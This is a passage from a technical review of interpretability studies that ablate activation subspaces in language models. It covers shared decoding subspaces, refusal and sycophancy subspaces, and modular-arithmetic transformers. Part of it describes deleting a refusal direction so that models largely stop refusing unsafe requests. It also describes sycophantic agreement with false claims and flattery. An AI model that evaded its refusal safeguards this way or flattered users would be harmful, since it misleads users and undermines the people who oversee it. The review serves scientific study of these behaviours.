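The 17 components common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, each of which can write along many directions. DecodeShare looks for shared directions instead of shared components. Shao and colleagues propose that a model's choice of each next token depends on a small subspace common to many tasks, and they test this by deleting the subspace while the model answers questions from a range of benchmarks.

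### How DecodeShare finds the subspace

A language model processes a prompt in a single pass, called prefill, and stores the keys and values that attention will need later. It then generates its answer one token at a time, in a stage called decoding, and reuses the stored keys and values to attend to the prompt without recomputing them. A token's activations are the same, apart from rounding, whichever stage computes them, so the two stages differ in which tokens the model processes. Shao and colleagues want directions that matter at the tokens where the model produces its answer, so they record activations during decoding.

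They take 128 prompts from each task, let the model generate, and record the activation at one layer for every generated token. They then centre and pool an equal number of activations from each task, and keep enough principal components to cover 95% of the variance. In the strict version, a component counts as shared if it accounts for at least 0.001 of every task's variance within the retained components.

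With eight tasks, layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat has 2,989 components, and 109 of them count as shared. If the variance were spread evenly, each component would hold about 0.00033 of it, so the default threshold of 0.001 is about three times the average. The 109 shared components are 3.6% of the total and must together hold at least 10.9% of each task's variance. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 gives 2,353 shared components, and raising it to 0.01 leaves one. At the default threshold, three other models of similar size have between 73 and 124 shared components, or 2–3% of the layer's width.

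To rule out coincidence, Shao and colleagues shuffled each task's variance shares among the components and, separately, randomly rotated the activations. Hardly any shared directions remained in either case. The tasks therefore do vary along common directions, though these could still be background directions.

The set also depends on the choice of tasks. With 13 tasks instead of eight, no direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat passed the threshold for every task, though 35 passed for at least eight of the 13. The other three models had 56 to 122 directions shared by all 13. Shao and colleagues point out that a single unusual task can exclude a direction shared by all the others.

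### Scores fall to the guessing rate

Shao and colleagues remove the subspace by projection ablation, which sets the activation's component inside it to zero. They do this only during decoding, so the stored keys and values for the prompt stay intact. They also never ablate the prompt's first token, where Llama models usually have their very large constant activations, so zeroing those activations cannot explain the damage.

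In the main comparison, Shao and colleagues removed 48 shared directions at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They scored the model by forced choice, counting the answer option it gave the highest probability as its choice, so it could not fail just by writing its answer in the wrong format. The table also includes the accuracy expected from guessing, which depends on the number of options.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Intact model | Shared subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
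|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 53.3% | 23.1% | 53.5% |
| StrategyQA | 50% | 49.6% | 52.8% | 49.6% |
| PIQA | 50% | 69.1% | 52.7% | 69.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | 51.5% | 26.5% | 51.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 51.2% | 27.2% | 51.8% |
| QASC | 12.5% | 48.9% | 13.7% | 49.5% |
| LogiQA | 25% | 32.1% | 23.2% | 32.1% |

Removing the shared subspace lowers accuracy by 19.5 percentage points on average, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension changes it by 0.3 points. Removing 48 directions estimated from the last token of each prompt changes accuracy by 0.2 points.

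The losses range from 35 points on QASC to none on StrategyQA, almost entirely because the intact model's accuracy was further above chance on some tasks than on others. The differences are therefore little evidence that some tasks rely on the subspace more than others. The intact model was 36 points above chance on QASC and lost 35, and it was seven points above chance on LogiQA and lost nine. On StrategyQA it was already at chance. On average, accuracy falls from 50.8% to 31.3%, compared with 29.6% for guessing.

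The ablation therefore ruins performance on every task where the model could do better than chance. If the subspace held a computation that only some tasks use, the model should still have been able to do some of the others. None of the seven benchmarks is an unrelated-task control, since all of them require the model to answer a question.

When the model writes its answers freely, ablation lowers average accuracy over eight tasks from 27.4% to 15.1%. The share of outputs that the model ends on its own also falls, from 90.8% to 45.3%, and average length rises from 92.5 to 144 tokens. Stopping at the end of an answer is a very general ability, so we would expect deleting background directions to damage it.

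### Removing equal amounts of activation

Random subspaces are a weak control because they contain so little of the activation. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that their selection rule favours directions with above-average variance. They therefore also compare ablations that remove the same energy, defined as the average squared length of the deleted component:

energy = average of ‖Qᵀh‖²,

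where the columns of Q are the deleted directions. They build the controls from principal components that did not count as shared. One control has as many dimensions as the shared subspace but multiplies the subtraction until the energy matches. If the shared subspace has 16 times the energy of the control subspace, the multiplier is 4. A component c then becomes c − 4c = −3c, so the control reverses and triples it instead of removing it. The other control avoids this problem by removing more directions, each exactly once. Matching the shared subspace takes 1,843 of them.

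| Benchmark | Intact model | Shared subspace removed | Control with multiplied subtraction | Control with 1,843 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 51.7% | 21.7% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.4% | 27.0% | 41.0% | 46.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 51.2% | 27.2% | 45.4% | 48.0% |

The control with 1,843 directions is the paper's strongest evidence that the shared directions in particular matter. Deleting nearly half of the stream's 4,096 dimensions does little harm if the shared ones remain, perhaps partly because layers above the ablation can still access the intact prompt through attention. The amount of activation removed cannot explain the difference between this control and the shared subspace.

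The amount removed does matter at higher strengths. When Shao and colleagues increased the strength of the removal by half, the control with multiplied subtraction also reduced accuracy, to 24.0% on CommonsenseQA and 28.8% on ARC-Challenge. The control with more directions could no longer match the energy removed, apparently because it had already used all 2,705 non-shared components.

Both background directions and a shared computation would pass the energy-matched test. The test shows that the model depends more on the shared directions than on others with the same energy, but it doesn't show what the model uses them for.

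### Leaving out the task under test

A pooled subspace might include directions that matter only because the task under test helped select them. Shao and colleagues therefore re-estimated the subspace without one task, removed this new subspace while the model performed the omitted task, and repeated this for each task.

Accuracy on the held-out tasks still fell. The average in free generation was again 15.1%, compared with 27.1% for the random control. With forced choice, the average over eight tasks fell from 40.1% to 33.9%, while the control left it at 40.3%. This loss is much smaller than in the main comparison, with CommonsenseQA, for example, losing 4 points instead of 30. The paper does not explain the smaller forced-choice loss, but it probably comes from some difference between the experiments other than holding tasks out, because in free generation CommonsenseQA lost slightly more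 when it was held out than when it was included.

Leaving a task out guards against overfitting, but it cannot separate shared computation from background directions that every text needs. Any seven tasks would reveal such a direction, and deleting it would harm the eighth. A computation shared by only two of the tasks would not qualify for the shared subspace.

The paper's results also conflict on whether the subspace is special to decoding. In the main comparison, directions estimated from the prompts did no harm. In an appendix experiment with 126 directions, they did about as much harm as directions estimated during decoding on most forced-choice tasks. CommonsenseQA accuracy fell from 55.6% to 20.4% with the prompt-based directions and to 23.8% with the decoding-based ones. On GSM8K, however, a set of school maths problems that the model answers by writing out a solution, accuracy stayed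 at 19.1% with the prompt-based directions and fell to 0.3% with the decoding-based ones. The forced-choice scores mostly do not show a difference between the stages, although Shao and colleagues present the appendix results as support for one.

### Restoring the removed component

Shao and colleagues also test whether putting the deleted component back, which they call patchback, is enough to restore the correct answer. They select flips, questions that the intact model answers correctly and the ablated model answers incorrectly. They save the shared component from the intact run and patch it into the ablated run.

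In all nine combinations of model and layer, restoring the shared-subspace component at every decoding step rescued 100% of the flips in multiple-choice tasks, while restoring a component from outside the subspace rescued none. The definitions of the ablation and the patch guarantee both results, though Shao and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that the effect is specific to the shared subspace.

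An ablation at layer 10 cannot affect anything below it. In forced choice, the experimenter also supplies the answer tokens, so the activation h that reaches the ablation is the same in both runs at every step. Complete removal turns it into h − QQᵀh, which has no component left inside the subspace. The patch adds QQᵀh, and the result is

h − QQᵀh + QQᵀh = h.

The patched run is identical to the intact run. In an example from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the correct answer leads by 5.19 in both.

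The patch outside the subspace fails for the same reason. The ablation left everything outside the subspace unchanged, so copying a component from there replaces it with the same value. The patch rescued 0 of 2,654 flips across the nine combinations, which supports this reading, because a patch that changed the activation would probably have corrected a few answers by chance.

The evidence has to come from the other patches. The table shows how many flips Shao and colleagues rescued by restoring the component only at the first decoding step, by inserting a random vector of matched energy into the shared subspace, and by patching a random subspace.

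| Model | Layer | Flips | First step only | Random vector in shared subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4 | 202 | 84.2% | 19.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 449 | 85.7% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24 | 297 | 65.0% | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 4 | 91 | 100% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 10 | 97 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 24 | 192 | 100% | 19.3% | 19.8% |
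| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4 | 325 | 100% | 32.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 548 | 100% | 36.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24 | 453 | 100% | 37.5% | 39.3% |

Even the first-step results are less informative than they look. If an answer is a single token, its score depends on only one decoding step, so restoring that step recreates the intact run. This probably explains the 100% for Falcon and Qwen. In Llama, later steps evidently affect the score, but restoring the first step alone still recovers most answers.

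Filling the subspace with the same amount of activation in a random direction usually fails to rescue the flips, which shows that the model needs particular values there. This evidence is weaker in Qwen, where random patches rescue between a third and a half of the flips. These controls cannot show whether the values have to come from the same question.

### Donors from other questions and steps

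Shao and colleagues tried to rescue flips in AQuA, a set of five-option algebra problems, by patching in the shared component from a different question that the intact model had answered correctly. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a component from another question rescued 78.7% of flips, compared with 75.1% for the question's own component. In Qwen the figures were 96.1% and 100%. Components from other multiple-choice tasks worked just as well in Llama. In two runs with about 40 flips each, they rescued 78.6% and 81.4%, compared with 73.8% and 79.1% for the question's own.

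Components from other decoding steps in the same answer were nearly as effective as those from the right step. On GSM8K and HumanEval's programming problems, a component from the wrong step rescued 36.0% of flips at layer 10 of Llama, compared with 38.4% for the right step. In Qwen, the figures were 67.9% and 70.2%.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the patch restores a shared channel instead of copying the answer to one question, and that the signal in the channel changes little from step to step. However, a constant background would also be almost the same in every question, task and step. The model's output would depend on the background being present, but the background would carry little information about the question at hand.

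Replacing the component with one from another input amounts to resampled ablation, which keeps what is common to all questions. If this barely affects the model's answers while zeroing the component ruins them, then most of the damage from zeroing comes from losing the common part.

AQuA is a poor task for this test, however. Llama-2-7B-Chat's forced-choice accuracy on it ranges from 17.7% to 27.2% across the paper's experiments, and guessing would give 20%, so many of the answers that the ablation "flipped" may have been lucky guesses. If the model tends to guess the same letter, that letter will often be the answer to the questions it gets right. A donor could then also rescue a flip by transferring that letter.

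The constant-signal explanation also fits the later layers less well. At layer 24, donors from other questions rescued 36.4% of flips in Llama, compared with 57.6% for the question's own component. In Qwen, they rescued 24.6%, compared with 100%. Late in these networks, the subspace seems to carry something specific to the question, perhaps the answer itself. Checking whether the patched model switched to the donor's answer would help settle this, but the paper reports only how often the original answer returned.

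A constant signal isn't necessarily pure background either. The model could use it to mark that it is answering a question, in which case the signal would be present in all these benchmarks but absent from a story. The cross-task donors can't test this because they all came from multiple-choice questions. Donors from ordinary prose could, because they should still rescue answers if the signal is present in all text.

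### The missing test with mean replacement

Shao and colleagues subtract each task's average activation when they look for shared directions, but not when they remove them. With μ for the average, the component they delete is

QQᵀh = QQᵀμ + QQᵀ(h − μ).

They chose the directions using only the second term, the variation, and not the first, which is constant. Deleting both terms could ruin performance by removing the constant, even if the model made no use of the variation.

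This problem remains when the subspaces have the same energy, because energy is only a total. Suppose one subspace has a constant value of 10 along a single direction, and another has 100 directions that each vary around zero with a variance of 1. Both have an energy of 100. Deleting the first moves every activation by 10 units in the same direction, to a place it never normally occupies, while deleting the second sets each of the 100 values to its average. Deleting the first could therefore hurt the model's performance much more, even if the model doesn't use that subspace to compute anything.

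Mean replacement would separate the two terms because it deletes only the variation. If accuracy stayed near the intact model's, the damage in the original experiment would have come from deleting the constant. If accuracy still fell to the guessing rate, the model would depend on the variation inside the subspace, and the case for a shared computation would be much stronger. Neither the main text nor the appendices report this control, the size of the average inside the subspace, or the ablation's effect on predicting ordinary text.

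At layer 48 of Llama-2-70B, only two directions passed the threshold for being shared, yet removing the shared subspace lowered accuracy on four benchmarks by an average of 20.3 points. Such a small subspace could carry a very general decision signal, but it could also contain one of the dominant directions whose removal disrupts a network on any task.

### The case for a decision channel

Shao and colleagues argue that the subspace does more than support the model's general functioning. The damage from removing it could come from the answer letters that all the tasks share, like the labels "1" and "2" in Kean and Boix-Adsera's experiment. To test this, Shao and colleagues kept the subspace fixed and changed how the model had to answer. Removing the subspace lowered performance by 11.7 points with the original letters, 10.9 with labels such as "Option A", and 7.8 when the model had to score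 the full text of each option. Shared answer letters can therefore explain only part of the damage.

On GSM8K, removing the subspace during only the first, middle or last third of the generated solution lowered accuracy from 25.0% to 14.1%, 6.2% and 12.5%, respectively. The model evidently needs the subspace throughout the solution, not only at the final answer. This result is equally consistent with a channel for reasoning steps and with a background that supports every token.

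Shao and colleagues also divided a 32-dimensional version of the subspace at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat into a three-dimensional "readout slice" and a 29-dimensional core. Deleting the core lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 27.3%, while accuracy was 44.9% after deleting the slice. Using the core, simple classifiers called probes achieved an average precision of 0.966 for detecting digits (1 would be perfect) and 0.564 for detecting words associated with reasoning. Using the slice, they achieved only 0.132 and 0.041. The researchers conclude that the core stores structured information about the task and that the slice is an interface for reading it out.

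The core has nearly ten times as many dimensions as the slice, so deleting it should do more damage and probes should find more in it. Comparing the slice with three-dimensional pieces of the core would be fairer. The probes also detect information whether or not the model uses it. In the Mante networks, Saha and colleagues deleted the directions that best predicted motion and colour with almost no effect on accuracy. Information about whether the text contains digits or equations could help predict almost any next token, so finding it in the core is not evidence that the core is a decision channel rather than background.

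Another analysis compared the shared directions at layer 28 with the directions that represent output words. Shared directions aligned more than non-shared ones with words used to introduce an answer (0.283 against 0.213), but the same was not true of sentiment words (0.171 against 0.176). Shao and colleagues infer that the subspace is a scaffold for reasoning and checking answers. But the largest difference was for the newline character (0.374 against 0.204), which supports a role in formatting at least as much. Layer 28 is also close to the output of a 32-layer model, where directions often align with common tokens, so this result may not describe the subspace they ablated at layer 10.

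Their experiments with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the activations to push a model towards a certain behaviour, offer a more direct check. Vectors for three yes-or-no style tasks each had an overlap of about 0.4 with the shared subspace, which means that about 16% of their squared length lay inside it. Removing that part reduced the average push towards the correct answer by 19% on BoolQ and 6% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and increased it by more than half on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. The vectors should have lost much of their effect if decisions ran mainly through the subspace, so they can evidently influence the model's decisions without acting directly on it.

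## Refusal and sycophancy: removing one behaviour's subspace and measuring another

Shao and colleagues deleted a single subspace shared by all their tasks, so they could not compare pairs of tasks that overlap to different degrees. Sharma and colleagues made that comparison by estimating a separate subspace for each of several behaviours, deleting one subspace at a time and measuring the effect on every behaviour. They studied refusal (declining a request) and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

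Sharma and colleagues never delete a refusal subspace and measure sycophancy, or the reverse. Most of what they call behaviours are categories within one behaviour. The main refusal experiments use five kinds of request: harmful, deceptive, sexual, in breach of copyright, and against a platform's policies. The sycophancy experiments use statements about geography, history, maths, science and matters of opinion.

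### Cleaning the subspaces

For each refusal category, they paired prompts that made the same request under two instructions, one favouring compliance and the other refusal. They centred the activation differences and kept the top two principal components. Centring removes the average difference between the two instructions, so these two directions describe how the difference varies from request to request.

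To measure the effect of an ablation, they told the model to begin its answer with REFUSE or COMPLY and calculated the decision margin:

margin = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY).

Lowering the margin by 1 divides the odds of REFUSE over COMPLY by about 2.7. All five categories use the same two words, so an ablation that made the model favour the word COMPLY for any reason would lower every margin. The labels "1" and "2" caused a similar problem in Kean and Boix-Adsera's experiment.

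Sharma and colleagues were concerned that the choice between refusing and complying would make all the categories look alike. Suppose two categories each have a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction for the decision and one specific to the category. If the two category-specific directions are perpendicular, the overlap score is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, although the categories share only the decision direction. Sharma and colleagues therefore pooled the differences from all categories and defined the decision subspace as the plane spanned by the two components that correlated most with the margin. They projected this subspace out and estimated each category's subspace again.

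| Model | Average overlap before cleaning | Average overlap after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.246 | 0.266 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.301 | 0.332 |

The paper's main text attributes the high raw overlap to the shared decision, but these averages over the last 12 layers support that only for Llama. In the other two models, cleaning slightly increased the overlap. This can happen because the method chooses two new leading components after the projection, and these can be more similar to each other than the original two were.

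The cleaned overlap is still hundreds of times the chance level of about 0.0005. Some of this overlap may come from the instructions, which are identical for every category. A contrast unrelated to refusal, like Nadaf's style contrast, would have been a stricter baseline.

### One ablation moves every category

Deleting a category's subspace changed the margins of the other categories almost as much as its own. Averaged over the last 12 layers, the change was 4.06 for the category itself and 3.71 for the others in Llama, 5.03 and 4.73 in Gemma, and 3.11 and 2.99 in Mistral. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces, again a weak control, changed the margin by only 0.01 to 0.03.

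The table shows the results at one late layer. The angle is the smaller of the two principal angles between the category's subspace and the decision subspace.

| Subspace deleted | Gemma: angle | Gemma: own margin | Gemma: other four, average | Mistral: angle | Mistral: own margin | Mistral: other four, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform policy | 49.0° | −8.17 | −7.76 | 64.5° | −16.20 | −15.24 |
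| Copyright | 37.2° | +3.84 | +3.15 | 71.6° | −1.48 | −1.54 |
| Deception | 75.2° | −7.86 | −7.41 | 34.9° | −0.57 | −0.48 |
| Harm | 57.2° | −0.47 | −0.27 | 72.8° | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Sexual content | 79.7° | +0.98 | +0.84 | 56.4° | −17.27 | −16.81 |

Each ablation shifts all five categories by a similar amount. The choice of subspace to delete accounts for about 99% of the variance among the 25 effects in Gemma, and slightly more in Mistral. In Llama, the category measured matters more. Harmful requests moved most and copyright requests least, whichever subspace Sharma and colleagues deleted. Even deleting the copyright subspace lowered the copyright margin by only 1.88, compared with 2.30 to 2.79 for the other categories.

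This pattern also explains the asymmetry that the paper emphasises. In Gemma, deleting the platform-policy subspace lowered the margin for harmful requests by 6.71, while deleting the harm subspace lowered the margin for platform policy by only 0.21. Deleting the harm subspace hardly changed anything, including the margin for harmful requests, so the two directions estimated for harm may have little influence on the decision. Sharma and colleagues instead suggest that some categories act as upstream control points.

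Overlap can't account for the asymmetry, because the overlap of A with B is the same as the overlap of B with A. It also predicts the size of the effects poorly. The correlation between cleaned overlap and effect size was 0.43 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.21 in Mistral, so overlap accounts for about 18%, 3% and 5% of the variance. In Gemma, deception has an overlap of 0.69 with sexual content and 0.09 with harm, but deleting the deception subspace lowered their margins by similar amounts, 7.55 and 6.99. In the sycophancy tests, maths and science have an overlap of 0.84 in Gemma. Deleting the maths subspace lowered the sycophancy margin on science by 3.15, but deleting the science subspace raised the margin on maths by 0.25.

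### Closeness to the decision

Sharma and colleagues propose that an ablation has a large effect on other categories when both the categories overlap and the deleted subspace lies close to the decision subspace. The sycophancy results in Llama fit the second condition. The subspaces for science and maths came within 8 and 11 degrees of the decision subspace, and deleting either lowered every margin by 5.3 to 7.3. The subspace for opinions came no closer than 32 degrees, and deleting it lowered the margins by 1.1 to 1.9.

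The refusal results in the table don't fit nearly as well. Mistral's deception subspace is the closest to the decision but has one of the smallest effects, while Gemma's is 75 degrees away and has one of the largest. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, since an appendix on the larger models reports stronger effects at *larger* angles for several of them.

### Different subspaces for overlap and ablation

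The overlap scores are for the cleaned subspaces, but Sharma and colleagues deleted the raw ones, so an ablation could affect other categories through decision directions that the scores leave out. This is very likely in Llama, where all five raw refusal subspaces come within 10 degrees of the decision subspace. Deleting any one of them removes at least 97% of the squared length of some direction in the decision subspace (cos² 10° ≈ 0.97).

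In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues come closer to testing the overlap itself. They match directions from the cleaned subspaces of two categories in pairs, using the principal angles. If two matched directions are within 60 degrees of each other, their average counts as shared. The rest of each subspace, after projecting out the shared directions, counts as private. They then ablate each part separately, the nearest published equivalent to ablating only the intersection of two task subspaces. The table gives the results for Llama, where the two figures for each ablation appear to be its effects on the two categories.

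| Pair | Part deleted | Deception margin | Other category's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and sexual content | Shared | +0.88 | +0.91 |
| | Private to deception | +0.29 | +0.28 |
| | Private to sexual content | +2.67 | +2.64 |
| Deception and harm | Shared | +1.43 | +0.91 |
| | Private to deception | +1.68 | +2.30 |
| | Private to harm | +1.67 | +2.27 |

Every change is positive, whereas deleting the raw subspaces of these three categories lowered all the margins. The reversal suggests that the original effects in Llama came mainly from the decision directions, which the cleaning removed.

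Sharma and colleagues think the appendix results are often consistent with genuinely shared dimensions carrying the effects between categories. But deleting a supposedly private part also changed both margins, often more than deleting the shared part did.

Part of the reason is geometric. Let p and q be two matched directions of length 1. The shared direction is proportional to p + q. Removing it from p leaves (p − q)/2, and removing it from q leaves (q − p)/2, which lies on the same line. If both matched pairs count as shared, the two private parts are the same subspace. The last two rows of the table are almost identical because they show the same ablation twice, and neither tests anything private to one category.

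The test is cleaner in Gemma, where the overlap between deception and harm is 0.09. The largest cosine between matched directions is therefore at most √(2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.42, below the cutoff of 0.5, so no directions count as shared and deception's private part is its whole cleaned subspace. Deleting that subspace lowered the deception margin by 4.38. The harm margin fell nearly as much, by 4.09, even though the two subspaces hardly overlap and the ablation leaves both decision directions in place.

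Something other than the measured overlap must account for that effect. The decision may depend on more than two directions, or the ablation may change the model's preference between the words REFUSE and COMPLY. The ablation could also do general damage, but Sharma and colleagues did not measure any unrelated ability, such as answering factual questions or predicting ordinary text. Testing a harmless request under the same instructions would also have helped, because a similar drop in its margin would point to a general shift towards COMPLY.

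### Refusals with different causes

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) did include harmless requests, and they classified the models' written answers instead of comparing two labels. They estimated a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained unsafe requests, while others contained requests that lacked necessary information or required abilities the model doesn't have. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

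Adding any of these directions to the activations made the models refuse more often, and refusals of harmless requests rose in parallel. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. The result supports a common decision signal, but directions with a cosine of 0.5 would have partly similar effects even without one, because moving the activations along one direction also moves them half as far along the other.

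Removing the direction for unsafe requests had a more selective effect. The models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Those refusals evidently depend partly on something other than this direction, and the ablation can't simply have destroyed the models' ability to decline a request.

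### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares behaviours that differ more from one another than the categories in the refusal experiments do. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, although it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, whether or not the user's claim is true.

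One study used nine sets of arithmetic and factual statements to find activation directions for agreement with true claims, agreement with false claims, and praise. Each direction was the average activation on responses with the behaviour minus the average on responses without it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. The model seems to represent agreement in general first and distinguish true claims from false ones later, so whether two behaviours share a direction can depend on the layer.

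Vennemeyer and colleagues then added each direction to the activations and measured how often each behaviour occurred. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points. The largest change in either of the other behaviours is in brackets.

| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
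| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The separation between praise and agreement is fairly convincing, but these figures provide little evidence about whether sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate from each other. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. A single direction that made the models agree more with any claim could produce both results. Adding it would increase sycophantic agreement but not genuine agreement, which was already near its maximum. Reversing it would reduce genuine agreement, while sycophantic agreement would stay near zero.

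A test on 2,451 prompts about common misconceptions largely avoids this problem. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of its answers and with a true one in 6.2%, so both rates could rise. Steering towards sycophantic agreement raised agreement with false claims by 2.9 percentage points and with true claims by 0.1, while steering towards genuine agreement raised them by 0.9 and 2.9. A single tendency to agree would not easily produce this small double dissociation.

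### Steering after removing the other subspaces

Vennemeyer and colleagues also projected out one behaviour's subspace in five models and checked whether they could still detect each behaviour from the activations. Removing a behaviour's own subspace reduced its detection to chance, which is almost guaranteed because the detector uses a direction from that subspace. In later layers, the other behaviours remained detectable. In early layers, removing the subspace of either kind of agreement made the other harder to detect, as we would expect if they share a direction there.

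In Qwen3-30B, they also steered each behaviour after removing the subspaces of the other two, and steering remained selective. They describe the remainder as the component of a behaviour that the others do not explain, which suggests that they removed the subspaces from the steering direction rather than from the model's activations. If so, the experiment shows that the remaining direction is enough to change the target behaviour, but not that the model can produce that behaviour without the other two subspaces.

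These results do not contradict those of Sharma and colleagues. Sycophancy about maths and sycophancy about geography could depend on the same decision to agree, while praise depends on something else. This is consistent with the cosine of 0.68 between the directions for sycophantic behaviour in arithmetic and in general facts in one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The measurements also differ in sensitivity. A log-probability margin can shift without changing the answer, so it can detect effects that a behaviour rate misses.

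The two studies also intervene in different ways, which matters because adding a direction can change a behaviour that does not normally depend on it. To compare them directly, researchers could remove the praise subspace from the activations of Vennemeyer and colleagues' models, then measure both kinds of agreement and performance on questions that involve neither agreement nor praise.

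## Small transformers whose computation is known

Like the recurrent networks of Driscoll and colleagues, small transformers trained on artificial tasks let researchers check ablation results against a computation they largely understand. In these transformers, a shared subspace is neither necessary nor sufficient for shared computation. A transformer that does arithmetic in two languages can store both languages' answers in almost the same subspace but in different codes. Transformers that track several independent quantities keep them in separate subspaces but can update them with the same attention heads.

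### Addition on a clock

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained one-layer transformers to do arithmetic modulo 113, in which results wrap round to 0 after 112. Each network learned the arithmetic in two "languages" that share no vocabulary, so every number has a different token in each. Between input and output, both languages pass through the same four attention heads, MLP block and 128-dimensional residual stream. The data included no translations and no problems that mix the languages. Each network trained on 30% of the possible number pairs and was tested on the rest.

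Nanda and colleagues had worked out in 2023 how a network with a single language does such sums. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. If there were only five numbers, 0 to 4, each would be 72 degrees from the next. To add 3 and 4, the network would add 216 and 288 degrees. The total, 504 degrees, is a full turn plus 144 degrees, which is the position of 2. That is correct, because 3 + 4 = 7, and 7 becomes 2 when the numbers wrap round after 4. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and its attention and MLP layers combine them with identities such as

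cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

With 113 numbers, neighbouring answers on the circle are only about 3 degrees apart and hard to distinguish, so the network uses several circles with different frequencies. On a circle of frequency 40, each step is 40 times as large, which puts neighbouring answers about 127 degrees apart. The right answer gets the highest total score because it is the only one that fits every circle.

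Riemenschneider and Frank confirmed that their networks work this way in each language. When they kept only the average MLP activity and its five strongest frequencies, mean accuracy on addition and subtraction stayed between 94% and 100%. Removing those frequencies instead lowered every network's accuracy by at least 96 percentage points.

### One subspace, two codes

Each language's answer subspace was computed from activations at the equals sign, averaged over all problems with the same answer. The subspace is spanned by the eight directions along which these 113 averages varied most. In 20 networks trained only on addition, the two languages' subspaces had an average overlap of 0.944, measured with unsquared cosines, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces. The overlap fell to 0.577 when only the top two directions were kept.

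Despite this overlap, the average activations for the same answer in the two languages were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine of 0.015. Riemenschneider and Frank also read one language's answers with the output tokens of the other, a test they call cross-readout. This gave the right number 1.1% of the time, barely above the 0.9% expected from guessing.

The five-number circle shows how this can happen. Suppose language 1 places the answer c at 72c degrees, and language 2 places it at 144c degrees in the same plane. The subspaces are identical, so the overlap is 1. But the angles between the two versions of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and the cosines of those angles average exactly zero. Decoding one language's answers with the other's placement gets every answer wrong except 0. For example, language 1 places 2 at 144 degrees, where language 2 places 1.

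### Why addition does not fix the code

The networks have no reason to use one code for both languages, because addition remains correct under many renumberings. With the numbers 0 to 4, replace every x in a question with 2x + 1 and every x in an answer with 2x + 2, wrapping round as usual. Then 3 + 4 = 2 becomes 2 + 4 = 1, which is also true. The same holds for every other sum, because

(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b) + 2.

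Someone with two complete addition tables in unfamiliar symbols could not match the symbols in one to those in the other. For 113 numbers, there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 numberings that keep every sum correct, and no answer has the same number in all of them.

Other operations rule out some of these renumberings. Any number minus itself is 0, so subtraction makes 0 recognisable in both languages. The max operation, which returns the larger of two numbers, makes every number recognisable. Under the renumbering above, max(1, 2) = 2 would become max(3, 0) = 1, which is false. Riemenschneider and Frank trained 20 networks on each of five combinations of operations to test whether the codes agree where the task makes the numbers recognisable.

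| Training | Answers the task identifies | Subspace overlap | Mean cosine | Cross-readout of 0 | Cross-readout of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | none | 0.944 | 0.015 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Addition under two task labels | none | 0.928 | 0.003 | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Subtraction | 0 | 0.889 | −0.008 | 77.5% | 1.1% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0 | 0.855 | 0.039 | 65.8% | 0.6% |
| Addition and max | all | 0.924 | 0.843 | 27.3% | 12.3% |

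The codes mostly agree where predicted. Adding max as a training task raises the mean cosine between them from 0.015 to 0.843. Training on addition under a second label has no such effect, so the extra training does not explain the increase. Subspace overlap is high in every case, so it is almost no help in determining whether the codes match.

Even with max, cross-readout succeeds for only about one answer in eight. Riemenschneider and Frank point out that it requires more than similar directions. They subtract each language's average before calculating the cosine, whereas cross-readout uses the whole activation, including any constant difference between the languages. A small mismatch may also be enough to produce the wrong number out of 113.

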